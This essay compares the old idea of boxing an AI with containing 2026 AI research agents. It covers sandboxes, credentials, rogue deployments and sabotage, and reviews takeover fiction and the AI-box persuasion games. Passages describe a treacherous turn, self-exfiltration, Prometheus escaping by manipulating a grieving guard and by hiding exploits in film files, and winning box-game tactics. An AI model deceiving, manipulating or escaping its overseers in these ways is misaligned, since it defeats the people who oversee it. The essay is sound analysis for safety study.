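# AI research agents inside AI companies and the older idea of the AI in a box

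## What a sealed AI is, and what an AI research agent is

An AI research agent is a language model that carries out AI research or engineering over many steps, by writing and running code and using other tools. In 2026, the companies that develop the most capable language models run large numbers of these agents on their own code, computers and research. Earlier writing about dangerous AI often pictured a powerful program inside a sealed computer, and a catastrophe that starts when the program gets out. Much of the vocabulary (boxes, guards, escapes) comes from that picture, and some of it describes the agents poorly.

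### The sealed machine

The older idea is boxing, or containment, which means limiting what an AI system can reach so that it can act on the world only through channels its keepers choose. In the strictest version, the AI runs on one computer with no wired or wireless connection to any other. One human guard, called the gatekeeper, sends it questions and receives its answers through a single text channel, and can let it out.

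A developer might put an AI in a box in case it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals or takes actions the developer did not intend. The box is supposed to limit the harm a misaligned AI can do, but it does not correct the AI's goals. Boxing suits an oracle, a proposed AI that only answers questions, better than a system that has to change things in the world, because only the oracle can do its whole job through a text channel.

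For such a machine the question "is it contained?" has a single answer, because the program, the computation and nearly everything the computation can affect sit in the same place. The gatekeeper is the loose end. A gatekeeper who acts on bad advice carries its effects into the world while the machine stays shut, and a gatekeeper who gives in to persuasion opens it. (The AI-box game, in which one person plays the AI and another the gatekeeper, was an attempt to try out the persuasion by role-play.)

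### One request to an agent, step by step

A trained language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An AI company keeps the weights on its servers, and an agent there can do most kinds of work without access to them.

On its own, the model only turns text into text. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains that the model cannot open a file or run a command, so a second program, the harness, has to do that. UT Austin's course slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, divide each step among three layers of software. The model selects the next step, the harness checks it against a policy and routes it to a tool, and the operating system runs the resulting command with ordinary permissions.

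Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the full sequence for Codex, the coding agent of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Codex is a product for outside customers, but OpenAI's own researchers have used it too, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, according to a company statement that Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) quote in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

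Suppose a researcher asks such an agent why a training script keeps crashing. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the question, a list of the available tools, the name of the agent's working folder, and a description of its permissions (which folders it may write to, whether it has network access, and when it must ask a person before running a command). The harness sends this prompt to the servers that hold the weights. The servers run the model on it, which is called inference, and return text that is either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command that prints the end of an error log. The harness runs any requested command, adds its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The model can now take the error log into account and may request an edit to the script, then a test run. The loop continues, sometimes through hundreds of tool calls, until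 the model returns an answer with no further request.

As Bolin remarks, a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or changes along the way, rather than its final answer. An oracle, by contrast, only produces answers for a person to read.

The loop also has no single location. The model runs on one set of machines, and its commands usually run on another. In Codex, every request carries the whole conversation so far, so the servers don't need to store anything between steps. An agent keeps a growing text and a set of changed files from one step to the next, and it would be hard to say which computer to seal in order to box it.

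Developers run an agent's code in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment separate from other systems. The model itself stays outside the sandbox, on the inference servers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, builds its sandboxes from virtual machines (simulated computers inside real ones), limits on processes and on which files an agent can reach, and controls on outgoing network traffic. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about such tools, reports the company's reasoning that if credentials never enter the sandbox, they cannot leak from it, whether through a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected route.

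A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it, though. Codex's sandbox applies to the tool that runs shell commands, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. The shell is a sensible place to start because, as Willison writes in another post, it is the most powerful tool a coding agent has. But an agent with a sandboxed shell and an unrestricted connection to a company database is only partly contained. AI research also often needs more computing power than one restricted machine offers. To test an idea at scale, an agent has to start jobs on a shared cluster, a large pool of computers that also runs colleagues' experiments and perhaps the training of the next model.

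### What an agent may hold

What an agent can do depends on the credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that make other systems accept a command), code and computing power the company gives it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides an agent's possible permissions into access, write and execute. Access may cover computing power, the company's code, its secret algorithms and even its oversight mechanisms, which an agent could see just by reviewing code. Write permission matters most where the agent writes the code that trains later models. Execute permission lets it put that code into effect, for instance by merging it into the shared code base without waiting for an engineer. Unless the company deliberately sets limits, an internal system might hold all three permissions over its own weights, training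 or oversight mechanisms, or over those of its successors.

In April 2025 this was conjecture, and Stix and colleagues admitted that they knew of no public evidence about what internal systems could reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, provides some. It states that twelve months earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. The company splits the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It argues that better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with each extension of access. The claim that the likelihood has fallen is Anthropic's own estimate, and the case for wide access relies heavily on it.

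The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to the company's internal Slack channels (workplace chat), internal documents and codebase for a review of one of its risk reports.

Companies can also restrict what an agent does. Charnock and colleagues give examples of what a developer might prohibit: putting code into production autonomously, accessing customer data unsupervised, a model modifying its own weights, and accessing clusters of AI chips. An agent without access to the chips could write large experiments but not run them, which is presumably why a company in a hurry would hesitate to impose that ban.

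### Three answers to "is it contained?"

For an AI research agent, containment has to be assessed separately for the weights, the running agent and the effects of its actions. These are in different places, different safeguards apply to them, and one can stay contained while another does not.

The weights are contained as long as no copy leaves the computers that the developer controls. A thief could copy them elsewhere, and in principle so could the model. A model copying its own weights out of its developer's control is called self-exfiltration, and it is closer to the escape in the older stories than anything else that can go wrong with an agent.

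A running agent is contained if it works only where people have put it, under the limits and monitoring they chose. The opposite is a rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, inside or outside the developer's computers. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which introduced the concept, defines it slightly differently, by the absence of the developer's safety measures, so an employee who skips those measures out of laziness also starts one. The older picture of a sealed AI has no equivalent of an internal rogue deployment. An agent that does AI development on a computer holding its own weights could start a second, unmonitored copy of the model there without the weights crossing any boundary. Monitoring can also have more ordinary gaps. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on ai.rud.is, the company's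 offline monitoring (a check of agents' activity after the fact) still did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters.

The effects of an agent's actions are contained if they stop where the people responsible intended. This is the hardest of the three to check, because effects travel through the channels the agent is supposed to use.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A researcher asks an agent to speed up the program that feeds training data to the company's next model. The agent reads the code, finds a slow step and removes it. The program now runs a third faster and passes its tests. However, the slow step was a filter that kept certain documents out of the training data, and none of the tests checked for it. A busy engineer approves the change, and weeks later the next model trains on the documents that the filter used to remove. The agent's own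 weights have not moved, and it stayed within its sandbox and its permissions. Yet it has changed another model, which may itself work as an agent in the same company.

It makes little difference to the example whether the agent removed the filter by mistake or for some purpose of its own. In a February 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic defines sabotage as a model autonomously using its powerful access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, for example by altering the results of safety research. Under this definition, the model may act inadvertently or in pursuit of dangerous goals, and it need not leave the organisation's systems.

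The company's safeguards are divided in a similar way. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has separate headings for the security of model weights, the monitoring of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) in internal use, and the monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Of these, only pull request monitoring would have had much chance of catching the missing filter.

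An AI can also affect systems outside the company while its weights stay inside, so a check on the weights alone would miss those effects. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, had acted on real systems outside the test. It said Claude had not exfiltrated itself or deliberately tried to escape the test environment in any of them.

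### Training, evaluation and everyday internal work

The safeguards around an agent depend a good deal on why the company is running it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, covers training, evaluation and other internal use separately.

During training, reinforcement learning gives the agent tasks in artificial environments, scores its attempts, and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This complicates monitoring, because if the training process penalised whatever a monitor caught, it could strengthen whatever the monitor missed. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier (an automatic detector) that it placed in its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

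In evaluation, the company measures what a model can do or is inclined to do. Testers may switch off safeguards to see what the model can do without them. The models in the July disclosure had been through safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to generally available models. However, the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems.

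Everyday internal work has no such separation, because the agent's job is to work on the company's systems. The code is real, other people depend on it, and the credentials give access to real services. "Training" and "evaluation" refer to what the company is doing to the agent itself. An agent that edits a future model's training code, as in the filter example, is therefore doing everyday work, and so is an agent that writes a test for another model.

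Everyday work is also the core of internal deployment, which Stix and colleagues define as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues object that "exclusively" leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside a company but are also available outside it. They prefer to define internally deployed models by their "privileged tasks": AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure. Their objection is reasonable, since Claude Opus 4.6 was on public sale in February 2026 and was also the model that Anthropic used most internally. But the definition from Stix and colleagues still works if "exclusively" applies to the particular deployment rather than to the model. Internal deployment is then the use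 of an AI system inside the company that develops it, whether or not the public ever gets access.

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. The paper gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. OpenAI's GPT-4 was available internally for six months before release, according to Stix and colleagues.

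## Sealed machines in early takeover stories, 1965 to 2017

Writers were describing projects that had a powerful AI to keep to themselves decades before any company had one. Four writers shaped the picture of the sealed machine more than most. They were the British mathematician I. J. Good, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Good describes no seal, Vinge brings one up only to reject it, Bostrom's takeover sequence works with or without one, and Tegmark's sealed machine earns its owners a million dollars a day.

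### AI research comes before any escape

Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

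As Gizmodo points out, people who quote this passage often leave out the proviso. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected the machine to help with its own control. That plan depends heavily on the machine's character, since one that wasn't docile could give bad instructions for controlling it. Good later suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970).

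Good (1962) gave more detail in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to reach that of a human baby. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

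In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) also has the machine do AI research early on. Brundage (2015), in a review of the book, describes a superintelligence as a system that "vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas". Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, programmers build a seed AI, which initially depends on them but gradually does more of the work of improving itself. In the second, it becomes better at AI design than they are, improves very quickly, and gains other abilities such as strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. In the third, it prepares covertly, and in the fourth, it acts openly. A box first matters in the covert phase, after the AI has done the research that makes it dangerous.

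Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, tells the story of an AI called Prometheus twice, with different endings. In the prelude, reprinted in the magazine *Nautilus* as *The Last Invention of Man*, a secret group inside a company, the Omegas, builds Prometheus to be extraordinarily good at one task, programming AI systems. They launch it at nine on a Friday morning, and by ten it has finished its first redesign of itself. By two in the afternoon the fifth version has far exceeded the Omegas' benchmarks, and by nightfall they have put it to work making money. Today this would be called internal deployment, with AI research as the first job, although the pace is much faster than anything a real company has reported.

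Three of these four authors directly describe AI systems working on AI inside a project. They say much less about the shared code, credentials and colleagues that such work involves in a company of any size, perhaps because in their accounts people and machines work side by side only briefly.

### What the machines could reach

In 1962, Good imagined low-grade robots that would take orders from people, but whose "brains" would probably be in the main machines, in continual communication with the robots' bodies. He also thought it economical for the machines to communicate with one another, so that they could act as one. He mentioned a box only in a joke that politicians might follow a machine's sensible suggestions if the machine came in a sufficiently impressive box.

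Among these stories, confinement first appears in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) argued that people could constrain superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own house with only limited data access to their masters outside. He thought even this kind of confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

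He also listed routes to superhuman intelligence for which a box would make little sense. One was a large computer network that might "wake up" together with its users. Such a system would be spread across the world before anyone thought of confining it.

Bostrom gives few details of the box in his takeover scenario. The AI may be on an isolated computer, perhaps for safety reasons, and if so it has to find a way onto the internet.

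Tegmark gives by far the most detailed plan. Prometheus runs on rows of computers in an access-controlled room with no internet connection. It learns from a local copy of much of the web, and its only output is messages and documents sent to one computer that the Omegas control. This is very close to the strict version of boxing, except that the output includes software as well as text for a person to read, and the software has to run somewhere else to earn money.

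The Omegas therefore build another container, a stripped-down virtual machine called Pandora's Box. They start with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Prometheus writes a narrow program for each kind of task, and the Omegas run it inside Pandora's Box on rented Amazon computers. A transcription program, for example, receives one audio file and returns one text document. The Omegas' system then wipes the memory and reinstalls the program, so the program cannot learn from one job to the next. Pandora's Box serves the same purpose as the sandboxes around today's agents, but it has far fewer channels to the outside.

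The Omegas earn more than two dollars from the tasks for every dollar they spend on Amazon's computers. Their money doubles every eight hours until their income levels off at about a million dollars a day, because earning more would attract attention.

The box also limits what the Omegas can sell. They consider making computer games next, which could earn perhaps $250 million in the first week, but a security specialist on the team talks the others out of it because a game needs full access to the player's hardware and cannot run inside Pandora's Box. They also rule out other software. They settle on animated films, which they think they can understand well enough to release safely. Later, when Prometheus designs better computer hardware, they refuse to build robotic factories that it could control directly. Instead, they hire scientists and engineers at several sites and give them Prometheus's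 research reports, pretending that each report comes from colleagues at another site.

The machine has only one narrow outlet from the server room, but it ends up designing much of the world's technology and advising on which politicians to support. Its output spreads almost everywhere through the Omegas and their thousands of unwitting employees.

### Guards and ways out

Vinge's case against physical confinement rests on speed. If the prisoner in the house thinks a million times faster than its masters, three years of its thought take about a minute and a half outside. Vinge argued that over years of its own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

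This can work even if the masters aren't foolish. They keep the machine because they want its advice, and some of that advice will have consequences they cannot foresee. If they refused all of it, they would be safe but would have no reason to keep the machine running.

The argument has a gap, though. Speed gives the prisoner time to prepare each message, but not more replies. If a master takes ten minutes to read an answer and type the next question, the prisoner waits about nineteen years. It can polish its words for as long as it likes, yet it learns how this particular guard reacts no faster than a slow prisoner would. Whether that is enough depends on how far pure thought can replace trial and error in persuading someone, and Vinge doesn't discuss this. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box games, from 2002 on, could not settle this, since both players thought at human speed.)

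Vinge called the fast prisoner only "weakly" superhuman. He thought a mind of a better kind, not just a faster one, would be profoundly different. A dog's mind running at great speed might never reach a human insight, and by the same reasoning, a human guard's analogies might not help much with a strongly superhuman machine.

Bostrom's AI can also escape an isolated computer in familiar ways, by persuading its gatekeepers to give it an internet connection or by hacking its way out. His larger worry is that the gatekeepers may have no good grounds for deciding whether to release it. Developers might watch how the AI behaves in a restricted environment and let it out only if it cooperates. But an AI with bad goals that understands this arrangement has the same reason to cooperate as an AI with good ones, since both would be released for it. Bostrom called the later change of behaviour the treacherous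 turn. The AI behaves well while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter, and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to succeed.

In Bostrom's story, AI systems run trains, cars and military vehicles for years. Accidents become rarer as the systems improve, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. After a series of good test results, the developers open the box themselves.

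The treacherous turn requires an AI that has lasting goals of its own, understands its situation and can conceal what it wants. One objection is that these traits might not develop together. An AI might try to deceive its developers before it was good at deception, and its failure would warn them. It therefore seems reasonable to expect some early evidence. This is less reassuring if the developers respond by training away the behaviour they caught, since they could end up with an AI that is better at hiding the rest.

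In the fourth chapter of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark returns to Prometheus and lets it escape. Prometheus could want to escape without hating its keepers. Tegmark compares it to an adult whom kindergartners have locked up and asked to help humanity flourish. Even an adult who shared that goal would try to get out, because the children's supervision would slow the work down.

Steve, a junior Omega who works night shifts and has recently lost his wife, is the guard who gives in. Prometheus recognises him by his typing rhythm and spelling mistakes, and puts a simulation of his wife on the screen. The rules forbid telling Prometheus anything about the team, but the Omegas have relaxed because it has never asked for anything improper before. Steve confirms who he is, then switches on the camera. The next night he brings in his wife's old laptop and connects it to the terminal so that the simulated wife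 can recover her memories.

The rest of the escape is technical. Nobody has updated the laptop's software since she died, so Prometheus breaks into it within seconds and leaves hidden programs behind. Steve takes the laptop home and, as a precaution, turns off his wireless network before watching a video she has left for him. The hidden programs break into a neighbour's network and from there into computers around the world. One of those computers attacks the gatekeeper computer from the outside, where its defences are weaker, and gives Prometheus full internet access. That last step only works if the gatekeeper already has some outside connection, which is a strange lapse for people as careful as the Omegas, although they did need some way to send the software to Amazon.

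Tegmark suggests keeping two people at the terminal at all times, recording everything, and allowing no communication except typing, to prevent another case like Steve's. He doubts that this would be enough, because a sufficiently persuasive machine might win over the whole group. He also describes ways Prometheus could escape without a disloyal guard. It could hide an attack in a film file and aim it at customers with old media players, or hide a puzzle in the closing credits that leads a curious viewer to run a program for prize money. It could also fake a hardware fault so that the Omegas take some of its drives away for testing.

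The film routes are perhaps more instructive than Steve's story. The attack would get through even if every Omega followed the rules, because Prometheus produces more material than they can check. Adding guards helps against manipulation through grief or flattery, but much less when there is too much material to check.

### When the harm begins

In Bostrom's sequence, an AI that starts on an isolated computer may deceive its programmers by hiding its growing abilities while it is still confined. It gets onto the internet early in the covert phase. There it can spread to more machines, earn or steal money, buy computing power and recruit people to act for it. It causes open harm only when it no longer needs secrecy.

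Tegmark's escaped Prometheus follows much the same order. It starts with no money or computers of its own and rebuilds itself on hacked machines. It earns its first million within a day on Mechanical Turk and moves to a rented computing facility. Then it sells the games that the Omegas had been afraid to release, which secretly use a fifth of the players' processing power for its own work. By the time it has secret robot factories, nobody can stop it.

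In the prelude, by contrast, Prometheus never gets out. Within three months of the film site's launch it is bringing in over $100 million a day, and the Omegas spend the money on data centres, companies, news channels and election campaigns until they control the world. Tegmark leaves open what they want, and in his later chapter he asks readers to suppose that the chief executive had goals like Hitler's or Stalin's. In that version the box contains the AI but protects nobody outside the company, because the danger comes from the people who control the AI.

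In a survey of early ideas about AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) describes D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one of the computers takes control of the planet. In the novel, the American computer controls nuclear missiles from the day it is switched on. Its builders have sealed it inside a mountain to keep enemies from tampering with it, but the seal ends up keeping the builders out too. The computer doesn't need to escape, because its owners have already connected it to the weapons.

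### The brain in a basement

The phrase "brain in a box in a basement" belongs with the long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, which began in 2008, over whether one small project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. It does not refer to boxing an AI. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve those tools, and asked whether investors should believe its promise to take over much of the economy. He expected progress to come from many groups borrowing and trading improvements, which would keep any one group's lead small. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite itself could leave the rest behind very quickly.

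In the phrase, the box is just a computer, and the basement means the team is small and obscure. Such a team might have a fast internet connection and no guard, while a large company in a crowded field could seal its AI thoroughly.

The two ideas support each other, which may be why people treat them as one. If one machine gets far ahead of the rest in a weekend, nothing outside can match it, and its box is the last barrier. If many developers have machines of similar ability, one escape matters less, and so does any one developer's box. Tegmark points out that the Omegas in his story grow rich only because they have no competitors, since rivals with similar software would have driven the price of the Mechanical Turk tasks down to almost nothing. He also notes that all his takeover scenarios up to that point assume a very fast improvement and a single winner, and that well-known researchers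 disagree about both.

### Six assumptions

Together, these texts suggest a picture of the sealed machine that rests on six assumptions. None of the four authors held all six, and some of the best early objections also appear in these texts.

1. Developers will want the system sealed. The Omegas cut Prometheus off from the internet and give up the games market rather than risk a breakout. Vinge had doubts. He argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind, and his reasoning applies to walls as well as to rules.

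2. The system reaches the world through one narrow, watched channel. Prometheus sends its messages and documents to a single computer that the Omegas control, and Vinge's prisoner has only limited data access to its masters.

3. The human guard is the weak point. Steve connects the laptop in *Life 3.0*, and the gatekeepers in *Superintelligence* may let themselves be talked into providing an internet connection.

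4. Escape is one recognisable event. In Tegmark's second telling, Prometheus is still inside when Steve starts the video and has copied itself out before he finishes watching. There is a definite moment of escape, though only the narrator notices it at the time.

5. Harm and the gathering of resources start only after the escape. This is the order of events in Bostrom's sequence when the AI begins on an isolated computer. Tegmark's prelude contradicts it, since Prometheus starts earning money on its first evening in the box, but it does so on its keepers' orders and for their purposes.

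6. One system acts alone. Good wrote in 1962 that there should eventually be only one of these oracles, under the control of the United Nations, and he expected an American and a Russian machine to connect themselves into a single one. Tegmark's Prometheus, before it breaks out, plans carefully so that its many parts on different computers will go on acting as one.

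## The AI-box experiments, 2002 to 2015

The assumption about the human guard was the easiest of the six to try out, because a trial did not need an AI. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has supported, played a boxed AI in a private text chat and tried to persuade the person playing the guard to let him out. He and a few others reported several wins over the next thirteen years.

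### The claim and the rules

Yudkowsky opens his page of rules with an argument between two unnamed people. One suggests keeping an AI in a box until its programmers are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than any person, would persuade them to open the box. The first person can't imagine how, since a guard can always say no. The second then offers to play the AI for at least two hours, with the first as gatekeeper.

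Yudkowsky argued that a transhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. Nobody could test that in 2002. The game tests whether a determined person can hold out against words alone when the persuader is another human, who is much weaker than a transhuman AI. A win for the AI player is therefore stronger evidence than a loss, since a transhuman AI might succeed where a person had failed.

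He played the first two games with no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum, and wrote the full protocol afterwards. Under that protocol, the AI player may lie, manipulate and promise anything within the story, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The only real stake is a small sum that the AI player pays if the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI. The gatekeeper loses only by releasing the AI voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. Neither does a concession that a real AI could obviously use to escape, such as accepting a blueprint for a nanotechnology device or granting read-only internet access.

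The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the minimum time is up, but may argue badly, ignore good arguments, step out of character or just keep refusing. The gatekeeper has full authority to release the AI and cannot consult friends or a committee. The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has supplied one, and if the gatekeeper wants a week to think it over, the AI player can say that the week has passed.

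Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read a winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them. If they don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, they can't reassure themselves this way.

### Wins and losses

Nathan Russell played gatekeeper in March 2002 and stood to gain $10 if he held out. David McFadzean played the same role in July for $20. Yudkowsky reports in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, that he won both games.

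The essay also describes three more experiments. People had started to offer him thousands of dollars, $5,000 in the example he gives, if he could persuade them to let him out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, won the first game and lost the next two. Then he stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He would say only that there was no clever trick to his methods and that he "just did it the hard way".

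In 2002, gatekeepers who gave in missed out on $10 or $20, but in the later games they had to pay a large sum. Yudkowsky also thought that the later gatekeepers, unlike the earlier ones, were merely curious and did not sincerely believe that a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them.

Tuxedage, a member of the discussion site LessWrong, lost a game as the AI in January 2013 and tried again that September. The title of Tuxedage's report, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, is a little misleading, because one of the two wins was as gatekeeper, when Tuxedage talked the AI player into giving up after 80 minutes.

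The other win was against SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had won all his earlier games. He paid $20 to play and another $40 when he lost. Tuxedage had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to consider and answer what the AI player wrote, and do nothing else meanwhile. Tuxedage also researched SoundLogic's personality and ethical views, and wrote a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, though there was time for seven or eight at most. Tuxedage planned to make arguments too quickly for SoundLogic to consider them carefully. SoundLogic had put his chance of losing at 1%, and at 10% after hearing about earlier games. The gatekeeper from the January game read the log and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. A reader later asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision, and he replied that after a fair bit of thought he did not.

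Tuxedage then accepted the two highest bidders as opponents, at $300 a game and $750 for a win, and lost to both. One of them, Alexei, had asked to control the facts of the story. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day he delayed, he could answer that in this world nobody died. His game lasted two and a half hours, and the game against the other gatekeeper, who was anonymous, lasted five. Both gatekeepers wrote that they had come close to giving in. Tuxedage later won once more, which made the overall record three wins and three losses, with two wins in five games as the AI.

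Outsiders still had only testimonies to go on until 2015, when one winner published most of a transcript. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes a game between two friends who were used to role-playing online. The gatekeeper put his chance of losing at zero, and pinkgothic, who played the AI, also expected him to win. The gatekeeper spent two hours asking the AI questions to run down the clock.

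The AI began its winning argument by claiming that isolating a thinking being is cruel and wears down its ability to think. It then remarked that its keepers could get around the damage by restoring it from a backup, and seemed to panic at the thought that they might already have done so. It pleaded with the gatekeeper to tell it that it was the first copy. He let it out some minutes later. As far as pinkgothic understood, he had run out of arguments for keeping it in, or could no longer return to them.

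This win has some problems. The players had agreed that the AI would lose after two and a half hours, but the gatekeeper didn't think to check the clock and released it after two hours and 32 minutes. Yudkowsky's rules allow a game to continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking, so the win would stand under them. The gatekeeper's computer also restarted during the game, and the two players reconstructed the missing part of the log from memory. An independent reader accepted the result but worried that the backstory, in which competent people had built the AI, may have encouraged the gatekeeper to trust it.

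In the top comment under the post, a reader said he would never have done what the gatekeeper did, which was the reaction Yudkowsky had expected. The reader still found the account convincing because he thought someone would let the AI out, even if he wouldn't.

### How much the wins prove

A single honest win refutes the claim that no human would ever let the AI out. The wins also give people reason to be less confident that they could resist. Alexei, who won his game, concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how likely you are to be persuaded.

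Secrecy makes it hard to check that the wins were honest. pinkgothic mentions that some people suspected Yudkowsky's gatekeeper of giving in to draw attention to AI risk. Yudkowsky's two defeats count against outright collusion, because a player who could arrange the results would be unlikely to choose to lose the expensive games. But a sincere gatekeeper could still have been too easy to persuade. Someone who worries about AI and knows that nothing dangerous will come out of an imaginary box has less reason to refuse than a real guard.

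The results cannot give a success rate either. Yudkowsky, Tuxedage and pinkgothic report six wins in eleven games as the AI, but the players chose themselves and each other. After the first games, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who recommended boxing and could not imagine losing, Tuxedage sold places to the highest bidders, and pinkgothic played a friend. People were probably also less likely to report games that ended in a dull refusal. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes another loss for the AI, in a game that the gatekeeper found uninteresting and didn't write a summary of. In September 2013 Tuxedage knew of a great many games but hardly any wins for the AI apart from Yudkowsky's and the one against SoundLogic.

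It isn't clear whether a real guard would be easier or harder to persuade than a player. In *AI box role plays*, a LessWrong discussion, one side argues that a real guard should be harder to convince because the decision matters. The other side answers that a player who wants to win can ignore the consequences within the story, whereas a real guard might open the box if that seemed to have better consequences. The games played for money fit the second view a little, but the comparison is loose. A $750 stake gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse that no argument within the story can affect, while a real guard's reasons would mostly concern the consequences that the AI is arguing about.

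A real guard could also think overnight or ask colleagues, which the rules prevent. For this reason, pinkgothic thought the defeated gatekeeper would be very good at the real job. But a real guard would have to hold out for much longer. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes giving in to a housemate after about four hours in a later game. She asks readers to imagine doing the gatekeeper's job for eight hours every day against a superintelligent AI.

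The usual reply to sceptics is that a real AI would be more persuasive than any of these players. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists some advantages it might have. It could draft many answers and choose the most persuasive, it does not get tired, it has no reputation to protect, and it could learn from its conversations with everyone else. These advantages are a good reason not to be reassured by the gatekeepers who won. They are weaker evidence that a real AI would succeed, because a stubborn gatekeeper's refusal might not depend much on the quality of the arguments. One of Tuxedage's readers compared the gatekeeper to a two-year-old who won't eat vegetables and can resist a far more intelligent adult through sheer pigheadedness.

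Even if the AI players had won every game, the results would support only the assumption about the guard. The rules treat the box as secure and exclude trickery and technical attacks. Tegmark's Steve would not have lost under these rules, because he connected a laptop without meaning to free anyone. The technical routes that agents took out of an OpenAI test environment in July 2026 would not have counted either. The game can show that a guard may fail even when the software and hardware around the AI are secure, but not that the guard is weaker than they are. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a judge to decide whether a gift had let the AI out, and left them for other people to try.

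### Measuring the persuasion of real systems

By 2026 researchers no longer needed a person to play the AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. Three were about political attitudes. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

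The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives, in percentage points, the human persuaders' effects relative to the control group and the AI's lead over them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
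| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The AI's lead in the last row comes from a comparison within one experiment, so that row does not add up to the same total as the others.) The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap, but the improvement in the debaters' own persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

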